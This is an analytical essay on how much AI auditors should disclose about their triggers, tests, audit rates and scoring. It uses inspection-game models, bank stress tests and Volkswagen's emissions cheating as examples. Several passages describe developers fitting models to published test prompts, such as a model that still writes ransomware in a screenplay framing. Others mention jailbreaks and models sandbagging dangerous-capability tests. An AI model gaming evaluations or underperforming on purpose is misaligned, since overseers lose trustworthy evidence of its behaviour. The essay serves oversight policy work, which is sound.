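# How much AI auditors should reveal about what triggers their scrutiny

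## What AI auditors examine and what they could disclose

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it as an evaluation "relative to a set of predetermined criteria". These criteria may come from a law, an industry norm or the developer's own promises. An auditor might check whether a chatbot will help a user write malicious software, or whether a company guards its models against theft as well as it claims. Every audit body also has to decide how much to reveal about how it picks models, what makes it examine one more closely, and which questions it asks.

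In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring a property, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests. They want auditors to do both for "frontier" models, those no more than a year behind the best, with deep access to information that companies keep private. They say nobody yet does this in full. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and most tested the model but did not examine how the company manages risk. People in this field therefore use the word "audit" loosely, often to mean a set of tests followed by a report.

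### Who audits, and what a bad result costs

Government institutes do some of the best-known testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, examines new models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to mandate requirements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run similar tests before release.

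Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on the developer's consent. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is among the few existing exercises that Brundage and colleagues count as a true audit. More often, outside evaluators get limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A company that has negotiated the date and scope of a test already knows much of what an auditor might have wanted to withhold.

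Audits required by law are newer. New York City has a narrow requirement, a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Illinois went much further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

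Developers face much larger penalties in the EU than in Illinois. The EU fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which for a leading product would probably hurt more than the fine. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first violation costs less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

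Where no law applies, an adverse finding mostly exposes a developer to embarrassment, a delayed release or a lost customer, and it may have no consequences at all. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, they could find no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Companies may have fixed other problems without announcing it, and Brundage and colleagues report faults that the UK and US institutes found and developers fixed before release. Still, a developer that risks little from an adverse finding has little reason to study the auditor's methods, whether to comply with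 them or to get round them.

### Being chosen, and being examined closely

An auditor decides whom to examine and, once an audit has begun, how closely to look. An audit trigger is a fact about a model or developer that prompts either decision.

How an auditor chooses whom to examine matters most when it cannot examine everyone. The EU AI Office had 145 staff when its enforcement powers began, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Office may open an evaluation if the information it has requested from a provider is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It can also receive complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies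 that build on a model, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. These grounds and channels are public, but a developer still has to guess which complaint or model behaviour would prompt an evaluation.

Every large developer in Illinois faces an audit every year, so the only uncertainty is how deep the examination will go. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope midway, since important problems may only become apparent during the audit. For example, if a model does far better on published test questions than on fresh ones of the same difficulty, auditors would have good reason to stop relying on the published questions and test further.

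Auditors need separate disclosure policies for how they choose which models to audit and for what prompts a closer look during an audit. A developer who learns the selection criteria may be able to avoid an audit altogether without fixing the model's faults, while one who learns only what prompts a closer look still has to undergo the ordinary examination.

### Ten things an auditor could disclose

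An audit body can publish or withhold each of the following separately.

| Item | What it reveals | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | What the auditor judges the model or developer against | In Illinois, the Act's requirements, which include following the safety framework the developer has itself published |
| The threshold for being covered | Whether the regime applies at all | In Illinois, training that used more than 10^26 computing operations, and revenue above $500 million |
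| The selection rule | Which facts can lead to an audit | In the EU, insufficient information or a need to investigate systemic risk |
| The weights | How much each fact counts | How far a model's autonomy counts, compared with its number of users, in an EU decision that it poses systemic risk |
| The audit rate | The probability that a given model, report or period gets an audit | In Illinois, certainty: every large developer, once a year |
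| The draw | Which models, dates or topics a random selection picked | The names of three models picked from twenty released in a quarter (an invented case) |
| The test design | What a test measures and how it runs | A test that asks for the same forbidden help in hundreds of different wordings |
| The test items | The exact questions and the expected answers | "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" in a test of general knowledge |
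| The scoring rule | How answers become a score | The instructions to a second AI model that judges whether each answer was a refusal |
| The results | What the auditor found | 83 of 100 tasks passed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 |

Some of these are easy to confuse, but an auditor can disclose one without the other. It can announce that it will examine one model in five without saying which models, and it can describe a test in detail without publishing any of the questions.

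"Weights" here means the relative importance of each factor, not the numerical parameters inside an AI model. The EU example in the table is about which models fall under the strictest rules. It shows that a regulator can name its factors without specifying how much each one counts. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists several, including the size of the training data, the number of users and the tools a model can reach, and then calls for an "overall assessment". Tax agencies go further and keep secret the formulas they use to score returns for audit.

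The standard is usually the most public item, and in Illinois the developer writes much of it. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits there as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards". But a standard can be secret, and the United States has a classified framework for testing models.

Current evaluation reports contain a fair amount of information about the tests but very little about the terms on which the evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Disclosing more about access, resources, selection and pay would hardly help anyone cheat.

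### Three audiences

Auditors can disclose information without publishing it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes three audiences: the developer, "trusted actors" such as governments and oversight bodies, and the public. The trusted actors are cleared third parties, meaning people whom the auditor has vetted and who accept limits on what they may pass on.

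Different information should go to different audiences. If auditors find a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, the developer needs the details to repair the model, and a government institute may need them to check other models. The public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker. The developer should not see unpublished test questions, but a cleared third party can hold them and check that they are fair.

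Audit reports can also be shared in more or less detail depending on the reader. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases its regulator, and a summary to everyone else. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and exempts any auditor's working papers that reach the state from freedom-of-information requests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer facing a possible fine receives redacted documents, while named outside lawyers and technical experts working for it may normally read the whole file, except the authorities' internal papers, if they keep it confidential.

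These separations have limits. The developer can read anything an auditor publishes. It may also learn the auditor's questions when the auditor puts them to a model running on the developer's computers. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues ask companies to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and the Commission may require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access during an evaluation.

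### Fixing the fault and fitting to the test

Suppose an auditor announces that a model must not help anyone write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and publishes the 200 prompts it will use. A developer runs the prompts and finds that its model refuses plain requests but complies when the user frames them as a scene in a novel.

The developer can fix the fault by retraining the model until it refuses to produce working ransomware however the user frames the request, including in ways nobody tried during training. Or the developer can train the model to refuse the 200 prompts in the test and little else. Both models score 200 out of 200, but the second still writes the ransomware when a user asks for it as part of a screenplay.

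The two models look identical on the published prompts, and only new prompts will distinguish them. ISED therefore recommends withholding part of a test set, so that evaluators can compare a model's score on questions that may have been in its training data with its score on questions that cannot have been. Withholding only a few will not help much, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The post concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially.

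Fitting can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which can include published test questions. Developers also have a motive to do it deliberately. Staufer and colleagues note that companies in many fields have strong incentives to game their audits, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) already listed "overfitting to audits" among the limits of AI auditing. Fitting can also lower a score. If a high score on a test of hacking skill would bring stricter safeguards, the way to game the test is for the model to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

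An audit body must therefore decide, for each item in the table, who should receive it and whether disclosing it would lead developers more to fix faults or to fit their models to the audit. The best argument for openness is that developers can correct only the faults they know about, and outsiders can trust or challenge an auditor only if they can see how it reaches its judgements. But a test predicts how a model will behave elsewhere only if nobody has shaped the model around that test, which is the best argument for secrecy.

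## Whether publishing a criterion improves models or only their test results

Announcing exactly what an inspector will check can produce more compliance than keeping it secret, even though people then ignore the rules wherever they know the inspector is not looking. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) explains why, using police patrols as an example. Drivers who know where the patrols are slow down there and speed everywhere else. If patrols are rare and their locations are secret, drivers may decide the risk is worth taking and speed everywhere.

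### Naming the checks or keeping them secret

Lazear's road has Z miles and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if an officer is there. When the locations are secret, the chance of meeting an officer on any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine is K × G/Z. Drivers speed on every mile if that is less than V, and on none if it is more. When the police announce their locations, drivers obey on those G miles, provided the fine exceeds the gain, and speed on the rest. Announcing therefore works better when

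K × G/Z < V < K

and secrecy works better when K × G/Z is greater than V. If the gain exceeds even the full fine, neither policy deters anyone.

Suppose an AI developer knows that the rules forbid ten behaviours, each of which it would gain from, but the auditor can check only two. If the auditor picks two at random and keeps the choice secret, it catches each violation with probability 0.2. The developer then complies on all ten if the penalty for a violation is more than five times the gain, and on none if it is less. If the auditor names the two in advance, the developer complies on only those two, whether the penalty is two or twenty times the gain.

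Lazear also considers a policy between these two, in which the inspector names a limited pool and draws the checks from it. The California Highway Patrol did this over the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada. In the AI example, the auditor could name five behaviours and announce that both checks will come from that list. Each behaviour has a 0.4 chance of being checked, so a penalty of three times the gain is enough to secure all five.

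| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Behaviours secured if both checks are secret | If the auditor names both checks | If the auditor draws them from a named pool of the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A pool of three works once the penalty exceeds 1.5 times the gain, so naming the exact checks is rarely an auditor's best option. If the penalty exceeds five times the gain, the auditor doesn't need to name anything.

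Real penalties may well be too small for secrecy to work. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. A secret check with a 0.2 chance of detection would then deter only corner-cutting that saves the developer less than $200,000, ignoring damage to its reputation, while a named check would deter anything that saves less than $1 million. The auditor could also raise the chance of detection without naming anything by auditing more often, but that costs more.

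Lazear's tax version shows why we shouldn't judge an auditor by how many violations it finds. A tax authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing which items it will check, but it collects more money by keeping them secret, because then everyone cheats and some are caught and fined. In the AI example, with a penalty of three times the gain, keeping the checks secret leads to ten violations, two of which the auditor finds. Naming both checks leads to eight violations and no findings, so the auditor looks idle even though it has prevented two more violations.

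### Developers who gain different amounts

So far every developer has gained the same amount from cutting a corner. Suppose instead that there are ten developers, some of whom gain 1 from each corner they cut while the others gain 4, and that the penalty is 10. Secret checks carry an expected penalty of 2, which deters the first group from cutting corners on any of the ten behaviours but does not deter the second group at all.

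If five of the ten developers have the smaller gain, secrecy secures 50 of the 100 behaviours and naming two checks secures only 20. If just one developer has the smaller gain, secrecy secures 10 and naming two checks still secures 20. Naming a pool of four raises the expected penalty to 5, so every developer complies on those four, for a total of 40. The auditor therefore needs a rough idea of how many developers have the smaller gain.

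Lazear gives a similar example of an exam whose ten questions are drawn from a hundred items of knowledge. If most items are hard to learn, then by his numbers an average student learns 2.5 items when the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 when they are secret. If most items are easy, the student learns 7.5 items when the questions are announced and 9.75 when they are secret. He concludes that tests should be more predictable for struggling students than for strong ones. By the same logic, an audit body could tell a newcomer with a small safety team what it will check, but keep its checks secret from a large laboratory.

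The model assumes that a check always finds a violation, that all violations do equal harm, and that developers know the odds of being checked. An auditor can allow for some of this, for instance by naming the most harmful behaviours first. The model also assumes that anyone who passes a check has complied, which is harder to allow for. This is true of a driver who passes a patrol car at the speed limit, but a developer whose AI model refuses all 200 published ransomware prompts may only have fitted it to those prompts.

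Schools had faced a version of this problem. Lazear cites work by Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, on students who switch to a new test covering the same kind of material. They do worse on the new test at first and then improve, but if they go back to the old test, they do worse on it than they used to. Lazear takes this as evidence that students learn whatever is on the current test. A rising score may therefore be weak evidence of improvement in anything else.

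### When a developer can fake a pass

Suppose the developer in the ten-behaviour example can either really comply and lose the gain of 1, or spend 0.3 to make the model look compliant in the check. If the auditor names two checks, the developer fakes both. The auditor then secures no real compliance but reports two passes, which may be worse than no audit if customers rely on them. Lazear's case for announcing holds only when the gain from cutting a corner is smaller than both the penalty and the cost of faking.

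Volkswagen used software to cheat on US emissions tests for its diesel cars. The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the official laboratory test ran a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

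Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met it in the laboratory. A BMW they tested the same way stayed within the limit on most routes.

Publishing the limit did no harm, since every manufacturer needed to know it to design an engine. Volkswagen exploited the test procedure, which was so predictable that software could recognise it. The software cost the company little, while real compliance would have meant extra spending on hardware, worse fuel economy or more frequent refills of exhaust-cleaning fluid. The EPA kept the limit and told manufacturers it would add tests under other driving conditions, which it did not specify.

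### Scoring developers who respond to the score

Computer scientists study this kind of faking under the name "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives a pass (1) or a fail (−1) to every possible set of features. A Contestant with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and does so if passing is worth more than that cost. The Jury wants its verdict on y to match the correct verdict on the original features x, so any change the Contestant makes in this game counts as faking rather than improvement. The Jury must commit to its rule before the Contestant responds, so publication in this model binds the auditor to the published rule.

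If an auditor knows how far developers can raise their scores, it can still reach the right verdicts by raising the pass mark. Suppose a model deserves to pass if it refuses at least 80 per cent of harmful requests, and any developer can add up to 10 points by drilling the model on the published prompts. The auditor sets the pass mark at 90. A model that really refuses 78 per cent can reach only 88, so it fails. A model that really refuses 85 per cent passes, but only after its developer adds five points through drilling that doesn't improve the model.

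Hardt and colleagues prove that for cost functions in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. For one natural class of cost functions, they show how the Jury can get as close to the best rule as it likes, even with incomplete information.

Raising the pass mark works badly when some developers are much better at gaming the test than others. In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik give each person two hidden traits: how they would act if nobody were judging them, and how good they are at gaming. An observer wants to learn about the first trait, but as the stakes rise, people put more effort into gaming and the results increasingly reflect the second. Two models that both refuse 80 per cent of harmful requests might each score about 80 when nothing depends on the result.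 If a licence depends on it, the model from the developer with the larger tuning team might score 95 and the other 84.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker should commit to giving data that can be manipulated less weight than its predictive accuracy seems to justify. This reduces the reward for gaming, so the data becomes more accurate. The commitment has to be binding because the decision-maker will be tempted to rely more heavily on the scores once they are in. An auditor could therefore publish a test and still learn something from it by giving the score only a small weight in the verdict and basing the rest on other evidence.

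### What secrecy costs honest developers

A secret criterion can do harm even if nobody tries to cheat, because people avoid anything it might penalise. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, examine this in bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) to survive a severe recession. Banks game the test if the regulator reveals the model behind it, but if the model is kept secret, they may invest too little in assets that are good for society, for fear of failing the test.

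For example, suppose a bank would earn 5 from lending to small businesses, and failing the test would cost it 40. If it believes the loans give it a 20 per cent chance of failing, the expected cost is 8 and it does not lend. If the regulator makes the test easier and this cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to 4 and the bank lends, but the easier test also lets through some loans it ought to stop.

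Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve underinvestment, but that some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. The regulator may do best to reveal its model in some circumstances and conceal it in others.

A nurse may need to ask a model how much of a drug is fatal. If a developer suspects that a secret test penalises answering such questions, it may train the model to refuse. A published criterion with an exception for clinical questions would prevent that, but it would also show a less scrupulous developer what the exception is.

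### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, long argued that its stress-test models had to stay at least partly secret. A 2020 post on a Duke University website, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, quotes a 2016 speech in which Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that with full disclosure, banks would tune their portfolios to the model's parameters and take risks in areas that the test captured poorly. Banks complained about the secrecy. From 2019 the Fed published the general structure of the models and their key variables, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result.

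In December 2024, under threat of a lawsuit from the banking industry, the Fed promised to go much further. Its detailed plan, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), followed in October 2025. The Fed would publish the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations of its 21 models every year. It would also invite comments on the year's imaginary recession, and on any important change to the models, before using them. A bank has a lot to gain from reading this material, because its test result determines how much extra capital it must hold.

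The Fed expected outsiders to find errors in the models, banks to plan better, and investors to judge banks' risks better. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also presented disclosure as a matter of fairness. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), she complained that the programme had limited transparency, results that swung unreasonably from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal. The bank groups that had sued welcomed the plan to let anyone review the models (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

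Michael Barr, another governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and would look safer in the test by using hedges they could not maintain in a real crisis. If they all favoured the same leniently treated assets, he argued, the system would become more fragile. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, so that they would all miss the same risks.

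Barr also argues that banks would object to whatever made the test too harsh and keep quiet about whatever made it too lenient, so each round of comments would tend to weaken it. He adds that annual consultation would slow changes to the models while banks went on inventing new products, and that the Fed could not take the details back if disclosure turned out to be a mistake. An AI auditor that publishes its criteria for comment should expect the same bias in the responses, since a developer has no reason to point out a test that its model passes too easily.

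Barr also calculated that changes to three groups of models, which the Fed proposed at the same time, would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That figure measures the effect of more lenient models, not how much banks would gain by gaming. Barr noted that the Fed acknowledged gaming would increase but did not try to estimate its effect on capital.

In *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, Guynn argues that much of what is called "gaming" cannot be told apart from compliance, and asks whether a driver who does 74.9 where the limit is 75 is gaming the limit or obeying it. The example is convincing because the danger comes from the speed itself. Similarly, a bank that sells a risky asset and keeps the money in cash has become safer, whatever its motive. But a bank that swaps the asset for an equally risky one whose risk the model underestimates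 has improved only its test result. Guynn finds the Fed's worry about this narrower kind of gaming more persuasive, but not strong enough to justify secrecy.

The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again dissenting. They largely follow the proposal, as Bao Yilong reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

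It is too early to tell whether Barr was right about gaming. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test, so it could first consider comments on the models. Banks therefore had little to gain from gaming the 2026 test, and the fact that all the large ones passed doesn't show whether he was right. The freeze does support another of Barr's predictions. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the consultation had already left banks with outdated requirements.

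Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted by Bao, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. This is close to what Frankel and Kartik recommend, since banks have less reason to game a test when less depends on the result.

### Telling regulators and telling those they judge

The Fed had to choose how much to tell the banks, but auditors can also disclose a criterion to people with no reason to exploit it. Talbert, in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), distinguishes "audit transparency", which lets regulators see how an automated system works, from "operational transparency", which shows its decision criteria to the people it judges. Those people can exploit the criteria. When lenders' scoring methods became widely understood, for example, an industry grew up to raise people's credit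 scores without making them any more likely to repay.

Talbert considers operational transparency risky when the people being judged have strong incentives to game the system, can work out how their inputs affect the decision, and face a measure that differs from the outcome it is meant to capture. In an AI audit, the developer is in the position of the loan applicant. It certainly has the technical skill to work out how its inputs affect the decision. Its incentive depends on the penalty and the value of passing, and the gap between measure and outcome depends on the criterion. The risk of publishing can therefore differ between criteria within the same audit.

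When all three conditions hold, Talbert would show the details only to regulators, auditors and vetted researchers. The US Census Bureau already lets researchers use sensitive data in secure facilities without releasing it. The people being judged would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they could challenge the decision, though Talbert admits that this is harder without the details. The arrangement also depends on regulators who can understand what they receive and are willing to act on it.

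### What to ask about a criterion before publishing it

An auditor should first ask whether faking a pass is easier than fixing the fault. Suppose a criterion requires two employees to approve any copying of the trained model's files. To fake this, a developer would have to falsify access logs and keep its staff quiet, which is probably harder than requiring the approvals, so the auditor can publish the criterion in full. But training a model on 200 known prompts may take an afternoon. If the criterion is a rule against helping with ransomware, the auditor can therefore publish the rule but not the prompts used to test it.

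The effect of publishing a criterion also depends on whether the check measures the harm itself. If a law requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, a developer that studies the deadline and meets it has fulfilled the law's purpose. A criterion that counts safety staff is easier to satisfy without making anything safer, because a company can change job titles. Most tests of a model's behaviour fall in between, because they observe real answers but only to a sample of the requests that users will make.

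Finally, the auditor should consider how much the published test leaves out. A test in English doesn't cover other languages, and a test of single questions doesn't cover long conversations. The auditor loses little by publishing a criterion that covers most of the harm and is hard to fake. But if the criterion covers only two behaviours out of ten, there must still be some chance that the auditor will check the other eight, or the developer will know that it can ignore them.

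## Setting the chance of an audit and announcing it

Lazear took the number of checks as given and asked whether to name them. An auditor usually also has to decide how often to audit, and every audit costs money. Game theorists call this decision the inspection game and have studied it since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. In its simplest form, an inspector decides whether to inspect and an inspectee decides whether to break a rule, and neither sees the other's decision first.

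### The game without an announcement

Suppose a developer gains 4 by violating a rule undetected and loses 16 if the auditor catches the violation. An audit costs the auditor 1 and catches a violation, if there is one, half the time. A violation does harm of 10, and catching it averts 6 of that harm.

If the auditor audits a violating developer, the developer gains 4 half the time and loses 16 the other half, an average loss of 6. The auditor loses 1 on the audit and an average of 7 from harm, a total of 8.

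| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | Developer 0, auditor −1 | Developer −6, auditor −8 |
| Auditor does not audit | Developer 0, auditor 0 | Developer 4, auditor −10 |

Neither side should be predictable. If the developer always complied, the auditor would save money by never auditing. The developer would then start to violate, the auditor would audit (since losing 8 is better than losing 10), and the developer would go back to complying.

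The only stable outcome is for both sides to use a randomised strategy, in which each chooses the probability of an action and leaves the action to chance. For example, the auditor could roll a ten-sided die and audit on a 1, 2, 3 or 4.

If the audit rate is p, the developer's average gain from violating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p. This is zero when p is 0.4, so the developer then doesn't care whether it violates or complies. If the developer violates with probability q, the auditor loses 1 + 7q on average by auditing and 10q by not auditing. These are equal when q is one third. In equilibrium, the auditor audits 40 per cent of the time, the developer violates one time in three, and the auditor's expected loss is 3.33.

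### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

Now suppose the auditor announces a rate just above 0.4 before the developer decides, and cannot go back on it. The developer would now lose more than it gained on average by violating, so it complies. The auditor's only loss is then the cost of the audits, about 0.4. It audits at almost the same rate as before, so nearly all of its gain comes from the change in the developer's behaviour.

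This is inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, show that the idea applies naturally to inspection. The inspector commits to the same rate it would have used anyway and is better off, while the inspectee's average payoff stays the same, which is zero for the developer in the invented case. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this result for any two-player game with this pattern of incentives, provided that the inspector prefers compliance at the equilibrium rate.

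The announcement has to be binding because the auditor will be tempted to break it. Once the developer believes it and complies, the auditor could save its 0.4 by not auditing. A developer that understands this will ignore any promise the auditor can quietly drop, and will keep violating one time in three.

Announcing the draw has the opposite effect. If the draw has a 0.4 chance of selecting the developer for an audit and the auditor publishes the outcome before the developer acts, the developer behaves like Lazear's drivers and complies only when it is due for an audit.

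| Policy | How often the developer violates | Auditor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No binding announcement | One time in three | 3.33 |
| Binding rate just above 0.4, draw kept secret | Never | About 0.4 |
| Rate of 0.4, draw published in advance | Six times in ten | 6.4 |
| Certain audit | Never | 1 |

If an auditor cannot keep its draws secret, it does better to audit every time, at a cost of 1. The next section covers field evidence on whether real people respond to unpredictable checks as the theory predicts.

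A larger penalty also has a different effect when the auditor can commit to an audit rate. Suppose the developer's loss on being caught rises from 16 to 36. Without a binding announcement, the audit rate falls to 0.2, but the developer still violates one time in three because that figure depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to AI oversight, identifies this as the "paradox of penalties" from earlier research. With a binding announcement, the auditor can deter violations at a rate just above 0.2, so the larger penalty halves the auditor's costs. A legislature that raises fines without giving the auditor a way to commit may therefore get fewer audits and no more compliance.

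### When the audits run out

Many audit bodies can carry out only a fixed number of audits a year. Von Stengel analyses a game in which the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods and the inspectee can count them as they happen. Each inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period but does not detect earlier violations.

Suppose the auditor has one audit to use over four quarters, and the developer again gains 4 from each undetected violation and loses 16 if caught. By von Stengel's formula, the overall probability of an audit should be one eighth in each of the first three quarters and five eighths in the last. If the auditor commits to this schedule, the developer complies until the audit happens, then violates in every remaining quarter. That means three violations after an audit in the first quarter, two after an audit in the second, one after an audit in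 the third, and none after an audit in the last. The average is 0.75 violations a year.

The auditor could instead make a separate draw each quarter, with a probability of an audit just above 0.2. A violation would then never be worth the risk, so the developer would comply all year, and the auditor would carry out about 0.8 audits a year on average. But in about 18 per cent of years the draws would require two or more audits, and an auditor that could pay for only one would again face the fixed limit in von Stengel's game. He suggests extending his model to treaties that set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

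Predictable audit timing is less of a problem if the audit can cover past conduct. An auditor who reads a full year of access logs can find a violation from any quarter, unless the developer has altered the logs. But if the auditor tests only the model currently in use, a developer that has just had its annual audit knows it has months before the next one.

### Whether an auditor can bind itself

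A statute can bind an auditor to a set audit rate, as the yearly audit requirement in Illinois does. The EU's AI Office has no such rate, and its small staff may limit how often it evaluates a model. An announced rate is more credible if the money for the audits is already set aside.

Reputation might replace a formal commitment. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one long-serving inspector facing a population of would-be offenders who think only about the short run and calculate imperfectly. In this model, an inspector who looks ahead does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate.

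This may not carry over to AI. The largest developers are few, plan years ahead and employ people to study their regulators. A reputation also takes many audits to build. If an auditor promises a rate of 0.4 and audits only three of twenty developers, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious, because an auditor keeping that promise would audit three or fewer less than 2 per cent of the time. But if it audits one of five, they can conclude very little, because it would audit one or none about a third of the time. In von Stengel's version of the game, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" whose probability others can verify, which would avoid the wait for a reputation to build.

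An overseer who cannot commit to monitoring can instead delegate it to a supervisor whose separate rewards provide a reason to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites earlier work showing that this can restore commitment. The supervisor might collude with the party it monitors, though, and the risk is greater where the developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

The rewards can also backfire. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (2004), Andreozzi finds that even when the inspector can move first, stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase violations. The invented case suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the whole 16 is a fine that goes to the auditor, and the auditor cares only about its income. If it announced a rate just above 0.4, nobody would violate and it would lose 0.4. If it announced a rate just below 0.4, the developer would violate every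 time and pay the fine in a fifth of cases, so the auditor would earn about 2.8. An auditor that keeps its fines should probably not set its own audit rate.

### Weak penalties and uncertain detection

If G is the developer's gain, F its loss when caught and d the probability that an audit detects a violation, the lowest audit rate that deters is

p = G / (d × (G + F))

With G = 4, F = 16 and d = 0.5, this gives the 0.4 used so far. If F is 4, the developer complies only if it is certain of an audit. If F is smaller, no audit rate is high enough to make it comply.

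An auditor with weak penalties can sometimes deter cheating by making the audit rate depend on past behaviour. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies providers that run AI models for customers and put up a deposit they can lose for cheating. At one deposit size in the paper, no constant audit rate deters cheating, but a rate that rises with a suspicion score does. A provider that cheats now can expect more audits later, while an honest provider's score falls to zero and it faces only a low basic rate. This works only if the auditor is bound to follow the rule and the score picks up real signs of cheating.

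Detection power is harder to deal with because an AI auditor may not know its own, and a binding rate that is slightly too low is much worse than no announcement. Suppose the auditor announces a rate of 0.41, believing that audits catch half of all violations, but they catch only 40 per cent. It needs a rate of 0.5, so the developer violates every time and the auditor's expected loss is 9.4, compared with about 4.2 if it had announced nothing.

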